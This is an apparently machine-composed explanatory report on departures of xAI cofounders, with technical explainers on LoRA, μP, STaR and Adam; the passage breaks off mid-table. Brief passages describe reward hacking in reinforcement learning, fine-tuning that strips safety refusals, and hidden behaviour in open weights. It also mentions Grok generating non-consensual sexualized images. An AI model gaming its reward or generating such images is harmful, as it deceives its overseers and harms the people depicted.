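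River AI announced a $1.1 billion investment on August 11. General Catalyst and AMP PBC led it, with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD as strategic investors. Y Combinator and the Singaporean state investor Temasek also took part. Axios and AMD's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), report the same amount and lead investors. Nvidia and AMD have a clear reason to invest, since River and companies that train their own models need a lot of chips.

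SiliconANGLE reports that the $1.1 billion combines a seed round and a Series A, whereas the talks in May concerned only the initial financing. The Next Web's statement that the round exceeded its target may therefore be too generous. River disclosed no valuation, so the $5 billion remains an upper limit that anonymous sources gave three months before the announcement. It is also unknown how much Babuschkin invested in the end and whether the $1.1 billion includes his investment.

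River says its founding team has experience from xAI and Tesla, two of Musk's companies, but its announcement doesn't name any of these people. The announcement calls Babuschkin a "co-founder" in one place and the founder in others, so he may have at least one co-founder.

### How the product works

River's first product, the River API, is a cloud service for retraining open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and charge for answers. According to SiliconANGLE, River supports models with 35 billion to 1 trillion weights.

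Changing that many numbers is expensive, so River uses a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The customized model then uses

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they have 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W. Many customers can share one copy of the large model, each with its own small adapter. However, thin matrices can express only fairly simple changes to W, so they work better for adjusting how a model does a task than for adding a large body of new knowledge.

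SiliconANGLE compares LoRA with retraining a model from scratch, which makes the saving look bigger than it is. The realistic alternative is ordinary fine-tuning, which also starts from a finished model.

Customers can use the adapters for reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaStar. For example, a developer at an insurer that wants a model to fill in claim forms would write a small program to score completed forms. The model attempts each claim several times, the program scores the attempts, and the API changes the adapter to make the better ones more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model. If the program rewards forms that merely look complete, the model will learn to produce those, which is the same problem that drew Szegedy to proof checkers.

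River runs the infrastructure for this loop. Usually one program generates the attempts and another does the training, and small differences in their arithmetic mean that the model being scored differs slightly from the model being updated, which can spoil the training over many cycles. River says its platform keeps the two consistent, moves new weights between them quickly and charges only for the text a customer processes, so customers don't pay for idle chips.

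Its best-known claim, about speed, has two versions. The press release says a company can "complete" a complex reinforcement learning run in 15 to 20 minutes. In the interview that same day, Babuschkin said that someone using a coding agent can "implement" such a run in that time. Implementing a run means writing the code and starting it, and the training could then take hours or days. His version is more believable for a trillion-weight model.

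Babuschkin's long-term goal is a model that each person can change by talking to it. When a user asks a chatbot today to be more casual, the request stays in the conversation and doesn't change the model's weights. He wants the request to start a short round of training. One method he mentioned is on-policy self-distillation. The model answers questions without the instruction, and a second copy with the instruction in its prompt calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities toward the second's until the first is casual without being told. Doing this repeatedly without damaging what the model already knows is difficult. Babuschkin said this kind of personal control isn't really possible yet.

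River also plans to make hardware. A job posting describes a chip designed by the company with a built-in machine learning accelerator, and River talks about personal AI that runs close to its user. Developing a custom chip takes years and a lot of money, which may be one reason River wanted $1.1 billion when it was four months old.

### The argument for open models

Babuschkin gave Taneja two reasons for building on open weights. Open models have been catching up with closed ones, thanks mainly to strong teams in China, and he expected them to get very close in 2026. He also said pretrained weights should be free for everyone, because models learn from what all of humanity has written.

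Babuschkin's plan for earning money while giving away weights is to sell the tools for customizing them. A company with its own data could have a small, cheap model that does one job reliably, without handing that data to a big AI lab that might become a competitor.

River's weakness is that rivals can offer the same free models. On November 10, 2026, MapleHill Labs' *River API Pricing* listed four models on River, each available elsewhere at a lower price. It also recorded an average uptime of 54.4 percent, which doesn't fit well with Babuschkin's report that early users find the service reliable. The site had no speed measurements for River, though, so its monitoring may have been incomplete. The prices are also only for running models, and River may compare better on training, its main business.

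All four models come from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Babuschkin had argued in August that the United States needs open models much better than China's, partly because someone could hide unwanted behavior in their weights and partly because Chinese labs might stop releasing theirs. He wants River to train its own models eventually, but it has not released one yet and for now depends on the Chinese companies' models.

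### What became of the safety aim

Neither River's funding announcement nor the condensed interview with Taneja discusses AI safety as a goal. The announcement comes closest when it says River "aligns AI directly to each user" instead of aligning one model to billions of people. Here, "aligns" means making the AI do what its owner likes, whereas alignment in safety research usually means getting an AI system to act on good intentions, including toward people other than its user.

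The difference matters most when the owner means harm. Developers train their models to refuse requests such as those for help with weapons, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals, sometimes by accident. A hosted service can at least watch what its customers do and cut some of them off. Once people have the weights on their own hardware, as River intends, nobody can take them back. A parent who worries about how children will grow up with AI, as Tegmark did at that dinner, might welcome a model the family controls but still be alarmed by what a neighbor could do with one.

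There is also a serious argument that spreading the technology widely is a safety measure. Many people who work on AI risk fear a small group that controls very powerful systems and answers to no one. Babuschkin may share that fear, since he told Taneja that he had always wanted diversity in AI so that no single company could decide what people may do. The Grok incidents are a fair example of the danger, because one change at one company altered the chatbot's behavior for all its users at once, and none of them could undo it.

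So River continues one of the concerns behind the 2025 announcement, that AI should benefit people in general, but it isn't a substitute for the safety research that Babuschkin said he would support. He told Taneja that AI may split in two, with superintelligent systems available only to governments and large corporations, and cheaper open models for everybody else. River would serve everybody else. If he is right, open models would have a limited effect on concentrated power. The call for a pause that Tegmark supported was about the most powerful systems, which would stay closed in Babuschkin's forecast.

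## Yang steps back because of illness, January 2026

Greg Yang gave up his job at xAI on January 20, 2026, after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection. He was the fourth cofounder to go and the only one of the six to give illness as the reason. He stayed on as an informal adviser, so news outlets differed on whether he had left. AI researchers knew him mainly for μTransfer, a method he worked on at Microsoft for tuning large models.

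### Tensor Programs

Yang has a mathematics degree from Harvard, according to DoNews' Chinese news feed *xAI*. He was a researcher at Microsoft for nearly six years and joined xAI in June 2023, according to Business Insider's *xAI cofounder is taking a step back*, which cites his LinkedIn profile.

His main project at Microsoft was a series of papers called Tensor Programs, about what happens to a neural network as its layers become extremely wide. A layer's width is how many numbers it computes side by side. Very wide networks can be easier to analyze, much as the share of heads is easier to predict for a million coin tosses than for ten.

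Yang's theory gives a way to calculate how a network of any design behaves in this limit. Microsoft's *μTransfer* compares the theory to autograd, software that saves engineers from working out derivatives by hand. The early papers mostly interested theorists. The fifth, which introduced μTransfer, was the first with a major practical use.

### Why a good learning rate stops working

Before training starts, engineers choose settings called hyperparameters. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. The network learns slowly if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, the steps overshoot and training can diverge, meaning that the errors grow until the run is useless.

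The largest models are too expensive to train more than once, so engineers can't find a good learning rate for them by trying several. They could tune a small model and copy its settings, but *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, showed why this often fails. They trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192, and the best learning rate shifted about tenfold over that range. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network either performed very badly or failed to train.

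A toy network from the paper shows the cause. It takes one number x, multiplies it by n weights U₁ to Uₙ, multiplies each result by a second weight, V₁ to Vₙ, and adds everything up:

output = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ)x

Engineers start with random weights. In the standard setup, each U has a typical size of 1 and each V a typical size of 1/√n. About half of the products are negative and largely cancel the positive ones, so the sum is around 1 in size for any width.

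With a learning rate of 1, one training step adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the network's error. The new output therefore includes this term:

θ(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)x

Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and their sum is about n. The term is roughly 256θx in a network of width 256 and 8,192θx in one of width 8,192, so the same learning rate has 32 times the effect on the wider network's output.

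Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would stop the explosion. But some parts of a language model, such as the lists of numbers that represent words, change by the same amount per step at any width, and they would hardly learn at a much lower rate.

### Rescaling by width

Yang's solution is to scale each layer separately, using rules called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. In the toy network, he starts V at a typical size of 1/n instead of 1/√n, divides the learning rate for V by n, and multiplies the rate for U by n. The troublesome term becomes θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²)x/n, which is about θx at any width. The matching term for V, θn(V₁² + … + Vₙ²)x, is also about θx, because each of the n squares is about 1/n².

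The fifth paper extended these rules to Adam, the training procedure that Jimmy Ba helped create. The table shows how each layer's settings change under Adam when the network's width doubles. The variance measures how widely the random starting weights spread around zero.

| Layer | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
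| Input | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Hidden | Halved | Halved | Same | Halved |
| Output | Halved | Quartered | Same | Halved |

With μP, the best learning rate for an image classifier of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. This makes μTransfer possible. Engineers set up the large model according to μP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large one.

### The GPT-3 test

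Microsoft and OpenAI tested the method on GPT-3. Igor Babuschkin, then at OpenAI, was one of Yang's coauthors, so the two had worked together on this problem before they cofounded xAI.

The team used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They cut the width to 256, which left about 40 million weights, or 168 times fewer. They tried many random combinations of settings on the small model, then trained the large one with the best combination. The tuning took 7 percent as much computation as training the large model. Yang advertised a 2022 talk, *Tuning GPT-3 on a Single GPU via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer*, by pointing out that one chip is enough to tune GPT-3, though not to train it.

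The resulting model beat the original GPT-3 of the same size on most of the selected tests and was comparable to the GPT-3 with 13 billion weights. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text, it scored 72.0 percent without examples in the prompt, against 67.4 for the original and 70.9 for the larger model. It did worse on one version of LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, scoring 74.7 percent with several examples in the prompt, against 79.1 for the original.

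It is less certain how much of the improvement came from μTransfer. The new model used relative attention, which uses the distance between words, while the original used their absolute positions. The team retrained the original for a fairer comparison but mistakenly used absolute positions again. They also had to train the new model with more precise arithmetic because it kept diverging. Either difference could have helped the new model. The finding that tuning took little compute doesn't depend on this comparison.

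The team also tested μP on BERT, an older language model. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights, which took about as much computing as training the 350-million-weight BERT-large once. The settings they found gave BERT-large a lower error than a well-tuned published version had. When they copied settings without μP, training diverged.

*Tensor Programs V* acknowledges the method's limits. Its mathematics covers width, while the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time comes only from experiments. Settings that stop a model from memorizing its training data, such as weight decay, don't transfer. The small model also has to be similar enough to the large one to share its best settings, yet much worse at the task, or nobody would need the large one. Yang and his coauthors didn't know why both conditions hold, and left the question to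 others.

### What later researchers found

Theorists have made some progress on the puzzle. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Soufiane Hayou, a coauthor of Yang's on the sixth Tensor Programs paper, with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths. The proof is for linear networks, which are much simpler than any language model.

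The most serious challenge is to the explanation of why μTransfer works. μP assumes that a training update lines up closely with the data passing through a layer, as in the toy network, where the squares all add up. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in language models and found that it holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, μP's lower learning rates for wide networks correct for a problem that has mostly gone away.

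In their experiments, weight decay kept the best learning rate stable for the rest of the run. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the common version, the shrinkage depends on the learning rate, so when μP lowers the rate for a wide network, it also weakens the decay, and the learning rate transfers poorly. In the "independent" version, lowering the rate doesn't change the shrinkage. The wide network's weights settle at a smaller size, so each update is larger in proportion to them, which cancels μP's reduction.

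On this account, μP mostly gives wide networks a gentler start. Kosson and colleagues could get most of its benefit by raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning of training. Weight decay turned out to matter a lot, although the original paper had put it among the settings that μTransfer can't handle. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research showing that the method helps mainly early in training.

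μP doesn't directly specify how to adjust the learning rate when training on more data, according to *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026). Its rules can also be hard to derive for new model designs. In *GQA-μP* (2026), Chickering, Wang and colleagues had to modify the theory to cover grouped-query attention, in which parts of a model share some of their calculations to save memory.

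μTransfer has held up better in practice than the theory behind it, and engineers still use it. *Summer-22B* (2026) describes a video model whose developers carried settings from 30 million to 1 billion weights, and from 1,000 to 100,000 training steps, with little adjustment. Kosson and colleagues list several open language models that use variants of μP.

### μTransfer at xAI

xAI listed μTransfer among its team's achievements when it launched, but there is only indirect evidence that it trained Grok this way. Kosson and colleagues write that Grok-2's configuration files "suggest" the use of μP, and they include it among commercial models whose training details are unknown. A copy of one such file on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, has a setting called "output_multiplier_scale" with a value of 0.5. μP can use a multiplier of this kind to scale the output layer, but an engineer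 could also add one for other reasons. The setting makes it plausible that xAI used Yang's method, without establishing it or showing what Yang himself did there.

### The diagnosis

Yang announced his change of role in a post on X, and Business Insider has the fullest account of it. He had fallen ill in early 2025 and thought he had recovered, but weeks later he noticed lingering fatigue and a loss of creativity. His symptoms got worse. Exercise or certain foods could exhaust him for days, and one week he slept 12 hours a day and still didn't recover.

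After several rounds of tests, Yang's doctor diagnosed Lyme disease, which Yang called "famously hard to diagnose". He was surprised because he didn't remember a tick bite. He thought he had probably caught it long before but hadn't noticed any symptoms "until I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026).

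A doctor diagnosed the disease, but the link to overwork is Yang's own explanation, which he presented as likely. He didn't blame xAI or complain about its working hours. He wrote that he felt lucky to have found the disease relatively early and wanted to get over it "so I can push myself even harder when I rebound". For now he would "go founder mode on my health", a joke about the total commitment startups expect of their founders. Musk wished him a quick recovery and added, "Maybe Grok will find a cure!"

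### Whether stepping back counts as leaving

The first reports differed on whether Yang had left xAI. Bloomberg Law used "leaves" in its headline but explained that he would be an informal adviser, while Business Insider wrote that he was "taking a step back". Three weeks later, Fortune (2026) wrote that he had "departed" for health reasons, and The Decoder (2026) counted him among six founders who "have now left". But *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, a news story from the same week, said he had "stepped back" and distinguished him from the founders who had "departed".

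Whether Yang's stepping back is called a departure affects the totals. Without him, only five founders had left by the time Jimmy Ba resigned in February. That is fewer than half, whether or not Musk is counted as a founder, so headlines saying half of xAI's founders had left depended on including Yang. Fortune's March count of nine out of eleven also included him.

Counting Yang among the cofounders who left is reasonable. He gave up his job immediately, and an informal adviser normally has no team to run and no fixed duties. News outlets were counting the founders who still worked at xAI, and he no longer did. But "left" can suggest a quarrel or a better offer, and there is no sign of either. Yang wrote as if he expected to return to hard work, though the published quotations don't make clear whether he meant at xAI.

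It isn't known how much advice he has given since then, or whether the arrangement continued after SpaceX bought xAI two weeks later. In late July 2026, IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article about the health of AI executives, still said only that he had moved to an informal advisory role.

As of December 2026, Yang has not announced a new job or company. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) names Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, but not Yang, as founders of Epochal, a forecasting startup launched in November.

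## Wu and Ba leave in the week after the SpaceX merger, February 2026

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, thirteen days after Yang gave up his job. Tony Wu resigned on February 9, and Jimmy Ba resigned the next day. Wu had led the work on reasoning, and Ba had led research and safety. Both thanked Musk in their farewell posts, and neither gave a reason for leaving or announced a new job.

### The SpaceX merger

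Musk announced the purchase in a signed statement on SpaceX's website, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the deal said it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The $1.25 trillion total came from a memo to employees.

SpaceX paid in its own shares, giving investors 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal* reports that some xAI executives could instead take $75.46 in cash per xAI share. Dividing the cash price by the exchange ratio gives a value of about $527 per SpaceX share. Someone with 10,000 xAI shares would have received 1,433 SpaceX shares, worth about $755,000. Together, xAI's owners ended up with roughly a fifth of the combined company.

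SpaceX's purchase of xAI was the largest acquisition on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000, according to IFR's *SpaceX purchase of xAI brings relief* (2026). Vodafone had to win over the shareholders of an unwilling target, but Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, which SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as "entities under common control". No independent buyer had therefore negotiated the $250 billion price, though it was close to the $230 billion valuation reported for xAI's funding round a month earlier.

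Musk presented the merger as a step toward data centers in space, where satellites would run AI models. Nolan reported that skeptics attributed it to xAI's need for a great deal of money for chips, electricity and buildings. Both explanations can be true. xAI had lost $6.4 billion on its operations in 2025, and SpaceX was better placed to raise money.

In February, SpaceX planned to raise the money by selling shares to the public, with a listing targeted for June. A preliminary prospectus dated June 3 offered 555,555,555 shares on the Nasdaq exchange at an expected price of $135, for a total of $75 billion. SpaceX had split each share into five in May, so $135 corresponds to $675 for each share xAI's investors received in February, a paper gain of about 28 percent in four months.

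The planned listing mattered to anyone at xAI who owned shares, because stock in a private company is hard to sell. It could have given people a reason to stay until the merger or made them feel free to leave afterward, but there is no evidence that it influenced when Wu or Ba left.

### Wu's research on reasoning

Wu came to xAI from Google and had also worked at Stanford. In 2021, two years before xAI was founded, he, Ba and Szegedy, three of the first six cofounders to leave, coauthored a paper on machine reasoning called *LIME*. *LIME* gave a neural network artificial exercises in deduction and other basic kinds of inference before teaching it to prove theorems.

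LatestLY's *Yuhuai 'Tony' Wu, Co-Founder of xAI, Resigns and Thanks Elon Musk* (2026) links Wu to STaR, Minerva and AlphaGeometry in a sentence about his contribution to Grok. All three were research projects from outside xAI, but they show what he knew about reasoning when he took charge of it at the company.

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", is the closest to how companies now train reasoning models. Eric Zelikman, Wu and two colleagues published it in 2022. Language models were already known to do better on hard questions when they wrote out their reasoning first, but teaching them to do this well seemed to require huge numbers of worked solutions, which people would have to write. STaR needs only a handful of these, plus a large set of questions with known answers. The training loop goes like this:

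1. Show the model a few questions with worked solutions, then have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in the set.
2. Keep the attempts that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, reveal the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep the reasoning if it does, but delete the hint, so that the example looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
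4. Train the original model on everything kept so far in this round.
5. Use the improved model to attempt all the questions again, and repeat until its scores stop rising.

Suppose a teacher needs one pen for each of 30 pupils, and pens come in packs of 12. A model that divides 30 by 12, gets 2.5 and rounds down to 2 has the wrong answer. If it is then told that the answer is 3, it may explain that two packs hold only 24 pens, so the teacher needs a third pack for the other six pupils. That explanation goes into the training set, which makes the next version of the model a little more likely to check for leftovers without being told the answer.

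Without the third step, the model would learn only from problems it could already solve, and each round would add more of the same easy examples.

The paper also connects the loop to reinforcement learning. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. Training should then change the model's weights in the direction that raises its expected score, which is the average over many attempts of

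1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer, r the reasoning the model wrote and ŷ the answer it reached. The first factor is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so failed attempts drop out, as in step 2. The second factor is the change in the weights that would make the model more likely to produce the same reasoning and answer again. STaR approximates this with ordinary training on the successful attempts, and adds the hints in step 3.

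Zelikman, Wu and their colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 72.5 percent with STaR and 60.0 percent when trained to answer directly. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 percent when trained to answer directly. On grade-school math problems, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 5.8 to 10.7 percent.

STaR checks only the final answer. On a test with five choices, a model that guesses will be right a fifth of the time, and when it is, the reasoning it wrote before the guess goes into the training set as a good example, even if it makes no sense. Szegedy addressed this problem by having a computer check every step of a formal proof. Wu's method gives up that certainty but works on any question with a known answer, including many that nobody could state in Lean.

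### Minerva and AlphaGeometry

For Minerva, a 2022 Google project, Wu and his colleagues took a language model with 540 billion weights and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. They kept the formulas intact, which the usual cleaning of web text often destroyed. At test time, Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers took the most common final answer. This works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while errors tend to produce many different ones. Minerva solved 50.3 percent of the problems in MATH, a collection of high school competition questions. The previous best score was 6.9 percent.

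Minerva had no way to verify its reasoning. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, solved this problem for geometry by pairing a language model with a program that makes only valid deductions. The program applies the rules of geometry to a diagram until it proves the theorem or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a point or a line, and the program tries again.

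A simple example is the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The deduction program might be unable to prove this from the bare triangle. Once the language model adds the midpoint of the third side and joins it to the opposite corner, the triangle is split into two smaller ones whose sides all match, so the angles must be equal. Choosing what to add is the creative part, because there are endless possibilities and no rule for picking the useful one. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong.

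The researchers trained the language model on about 100 million theorems and proofs, which a computer produced without human examples by generating random diagrams and working out what followed from them. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, compared with 10 for the best earlier program and an average of 25.9 for human gold medalists. Geometry suits this approach unusually well, though, because a fairly small set of rules covers most of what a contest problem requires.

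### Wu's job and his resignation

At xAI, Wu led the reasoning team and reported directly to Musk. Reasoning became much more important to the company while he was there. The first Grok answered almost immediately, while Grok 3 could work through a problem at length before answering. For Grok 4, xAI greatly increased the computing power it spent on reinforcement learning. It isn't public how much of Grok's training resembled STaR, but the basic idea of both is to reward a model for correct attempts.

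"I resigned from xAI today," Wu wrote on X. According to Memphis Flyer, he wrote that the company and "the family we became" would stay with him forever, and that he would miss the people, the "warrooms" and the battles they had fought together. He thanked Musk for "the ride of a lifetime".

Wu's only clue to his plans was that it was "time for my next chapter", in an era when "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains". His interest in small teams contrasted with the previous week's merger, which had made xAI part of a $1.25 trillion company. He didn't mention starting a company and may simply have wanted to work with fewer people, though people who leave big AI companies often write something like this shortly before they announce a startup.

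### Ba and the Adam optimizer

Ba was the founder best known to AI researchers. He studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and became an assistant professor there. When xAI launched, he was on leave from the university and the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto, according to Fortune (2023).

He is known mostly for Adam, the training procedure he and Diederik Kingma introduced in 2014. Training a network involves computing a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight went up a little. The simplest procedure moves every weight against its gradient by an amount proportional to the gradient's size. But gradients can differ enormously within one network, so a step size that suits a weight with a gradient of 0.01 will move a weight with a gradient of 100 far past its best value.

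Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages recent gradients g, and the other, v, averages their squares. With the usual settings, each training step does this:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − αm/√v

Here w is the weight and α is the learning rate. The full version also corrects both averages early in training, when they are too small because they start at zero, and adds a tiny number to √v to avoid dividing by zero.

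The size of a constant gradient cancels out in the ratio of m to √v. If a weight's gradient is 100 at every step, m and √v both settle at 100, so the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by α. The weight also moves by α if the gradient is always 0.01.

The step then depends on how consistent the gradient is. Suppose it alternates between 1 and −1, which usually means the weight is jumping back and forth across its best value. The squares are always 1, so √v is 1, but the gradients nearly cancel in m, which settles at about 0.05 in size. The weight then moves by only about 5 percent of α. Adam therefore takes full steps only where the direction is clear, and engineers don't have to set step sizes for millions of weights by hand.

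In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the original proof that Adam converges, and constructed a simple problem on which it never reaches the best answer. Adam also stores two extra numbers for every weight, which takes up a lot of memory in a large model. Engineers used it anyway because it works well on a wide range of networks with little tuning. Many language models have been trained with a variant called AdamW, which handles weight decay separately from the gradient.

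### Layer normalization

Ba's other widely used contribution is layer normalization, which he published with Jamie Ryan Kiros and Hinton in 2016. Like the batch normalization that Szegedy helped invent, it keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range.

Batch normalization compares each number in a layer with the same number for the other examples in the batch, the group that the network is processing at the time. The result for one example therefore depends on which others are in the batch, and the method works badly when the batch is small or the examples are texts of different lengths. Layer normalization uses only the numbers a layer computes for a single example. It subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are.

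If a layer produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized numbers are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an earlier part of the network makes all four numbers ten times larger, the normalized numbers stay the same. The network then rescales and shifts them by amounts it learns in training, in case a different range works better.

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used layer normalization in the design that now underlies nearly all large language models. Many newer models use a simpler version that skips subtracting the mean. Few people have contributed as much to standard training methods as Ba. He published Adam and layer normalization years before xAI existed, so the company could use both without him.

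### Ba's role and his last day

Ba led research and safety at xAI, according to Nolan. He reportedly lost some of his responsibilities in late 2025. That fits with Musk promoting Wu and Guodong Zhang and repeatedly reorganizing the company that year.

It is unclear how much authority Ba had over safety in his final months at xAI. From late 2025, X users posted large numbers of sexualized images that Grok had made of real people without their consent, some allegedly of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India's government demanded an explanation and British regulators opened a formal investigation, according to Memphis Flyer. xAI first limited the image tool to paying subscribers and only later restricted it for everyone. There is no public account of what Ba advised or whether he still had authority over this part of safety.

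Ba wrote a longer farewell post than Wu and sounded more excited about the future. He wrote that he was grateful "to have helped cofound at the start", was proud of the team, and would stay close to it as a friend, according to Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI*. He described xAI's mission as advancing humanity on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can use. Musk had mentioned the scale in his merger statement the week before.

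Then Ba wrote that it was "time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", meaning that he wanted to rethink his direction. The phrase is a joke about his own field, where the gradient determines which way a training procedure moves. He didn't say what was wrong with his old direction, and he didn't immediately reply when Reuters asked him about a Financial Times report of tensions over the performance of xAI's models (*Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus*, 2026).

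### The forecast of recursive self-improvement

Ba also predicted, "Recursive self improvement loops likely go live in the next 12mo," and added that 2026 would probably be the most consequential year for the future of the species. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Ba's deadline is February 10, 2027, which was about two months away in early December 2026.

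It looks partly right, and some evidence comes from Ba's specialty. In October 2026, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Optimizers*, put an AI agent in charge of the procedure that trains a network, a job Adam normally does with fixed rules. The agent monitored the training and rewrote the procedure's code as it went. On tasks without a tuned recipe, it matched or beat the best standard recipe.

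This is AI improving the way AI learns, but it isn't yet a loop. One of the networks in the experiments generates images, and a better image generator can't take over the agent's job of writing better training procedures. Whether Ba was right depends largely on how much of the cycle has to run without people. His forecast had come true before the deadline if AI only has to do a useful part of the work on its successors, but not if "go live" means a cycle that keeps going by itself.

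### Why the dates differ by a day

Nolan dates Wu's resignation to Monday and Ba's to Tuesday, which were February 9 and 10. LatestLY and The Next Web (2026) give February 10 for Wu, and Business Chief gives February 11 for Ba. The dates almost certainly differ because of time zones, since both men posted late in the day California time.

Wayt's *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* and Memphis Flyer both place Wu's post early on Tuesday and Ba's late that day. If Memphis Flyer used Memphis time, which is two hours ahead of California, Wu posted after 10 p.m. on Monday in California. Ba's post from Tuesday evening in Memphis would have appeared on Wednesday in London. California dates make the most sense because xAI had its headquarters there.

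The same detail explains why some articles put the two departures within 24 hours of each other and others within 48. The posts were less than a day apart, but they fall on Monday and Tuesday or on Tuesday and Wednesday, depending on the writer's time zone.

### Six of twelve

Ba's exit brought the number of departed founders to six of the original twelve, Musk included.

| Founder | Left xAI | Time since the previous exit |
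|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | April 2024 | – |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | About 10 months |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 13, 2025 | About 6 months |
| Greg Yang | January 20, 2026 | About 5 months |
| Tony Wu | February 9, 2026 | 20 days |
| Jimmy Ba | February 10, 2026 | 1 day |

Five of the six left in or after February 2025: Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba. Nolan counts Kosic among the five, but Kosic had left long before. "Since February 2025" is safer than "within a year" because the exact day Szegedy left is unknown, and he may have left slightly more than twelve months before Ba.

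Other miscounts come from leaving out Yang. LatestLY calls Wu the fourth cofounder to leave, but he was the fifth. Memphis Flyer gives the correct total of six but names only five people, omitting Yang. He is easy to overlook in a list of resignations because he was ill and took an advisory role.

The table also shows that departures sped up. xAI lost three founders in the roughly 31 months after Kosic joined in May 2023, then three more in exactly three weeks. As far as anyone knows, Yang's illness was unrelated to the other two exits, so part of that cluster is chance. But at least six other researchers had also left in the previous few weeks, according to Nolan. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that, on the day after Ba's post, Musk told the staff he had reorganized the company.

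### What Wu and Ba have done since

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a new job or company for either Wu or Ba. Ba was on leave from the University of Toronto when he joined xAI and might have returned, but there is no report that he did. In February, The Decoder described his professorship in the past tense.

Wu and Ba's silence stands out because several of their former colleagues have been so visible. Constantin's November 2026 article on the new ventures of xAI's founders mentions neither man. It covers River AI and the forecasting startup Epochal, which together account for four of the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk. Either man could be working on something in private. Kosic spent months at a company that kept its work secret, and the public learned where he was only when journalists found out. Wu and Ba could also be taking a break, and ten months is not long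 after nearly three years at xAI.

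## Why they left: Musk's account and what was reported

Elon Musk told xAI's staff on February 10, 2026, the day of Jimmy Ba's farewell post, that the company had outgrown some of the people who started it. He put it more bluntly on X the next day. His explanation could apply to Ba and Tony Wu, who had just left, but it can't explain the other four exits, which came before the reorganization he was describing.

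### The meeting and the four teams

The New York Times listened to the staff meeting and reported that it took place on Tuesday evening (Conger and Mac, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build an AI satellite factory on the moon*). Bloomberg puts it on Wednesday, probably because Musk published a recording that day. Musk said xAI needed a lunar factory to build AI satellites and a giant catapult to launch them. He also presented a new structure with four teams, and Babu and Hu of Reuters named the teams' leaders.

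| Team | Work | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Main language model and voice | Aman Madaan |
| Coding | Coding models and machine learning infrastructure | Manuel Kroiss |
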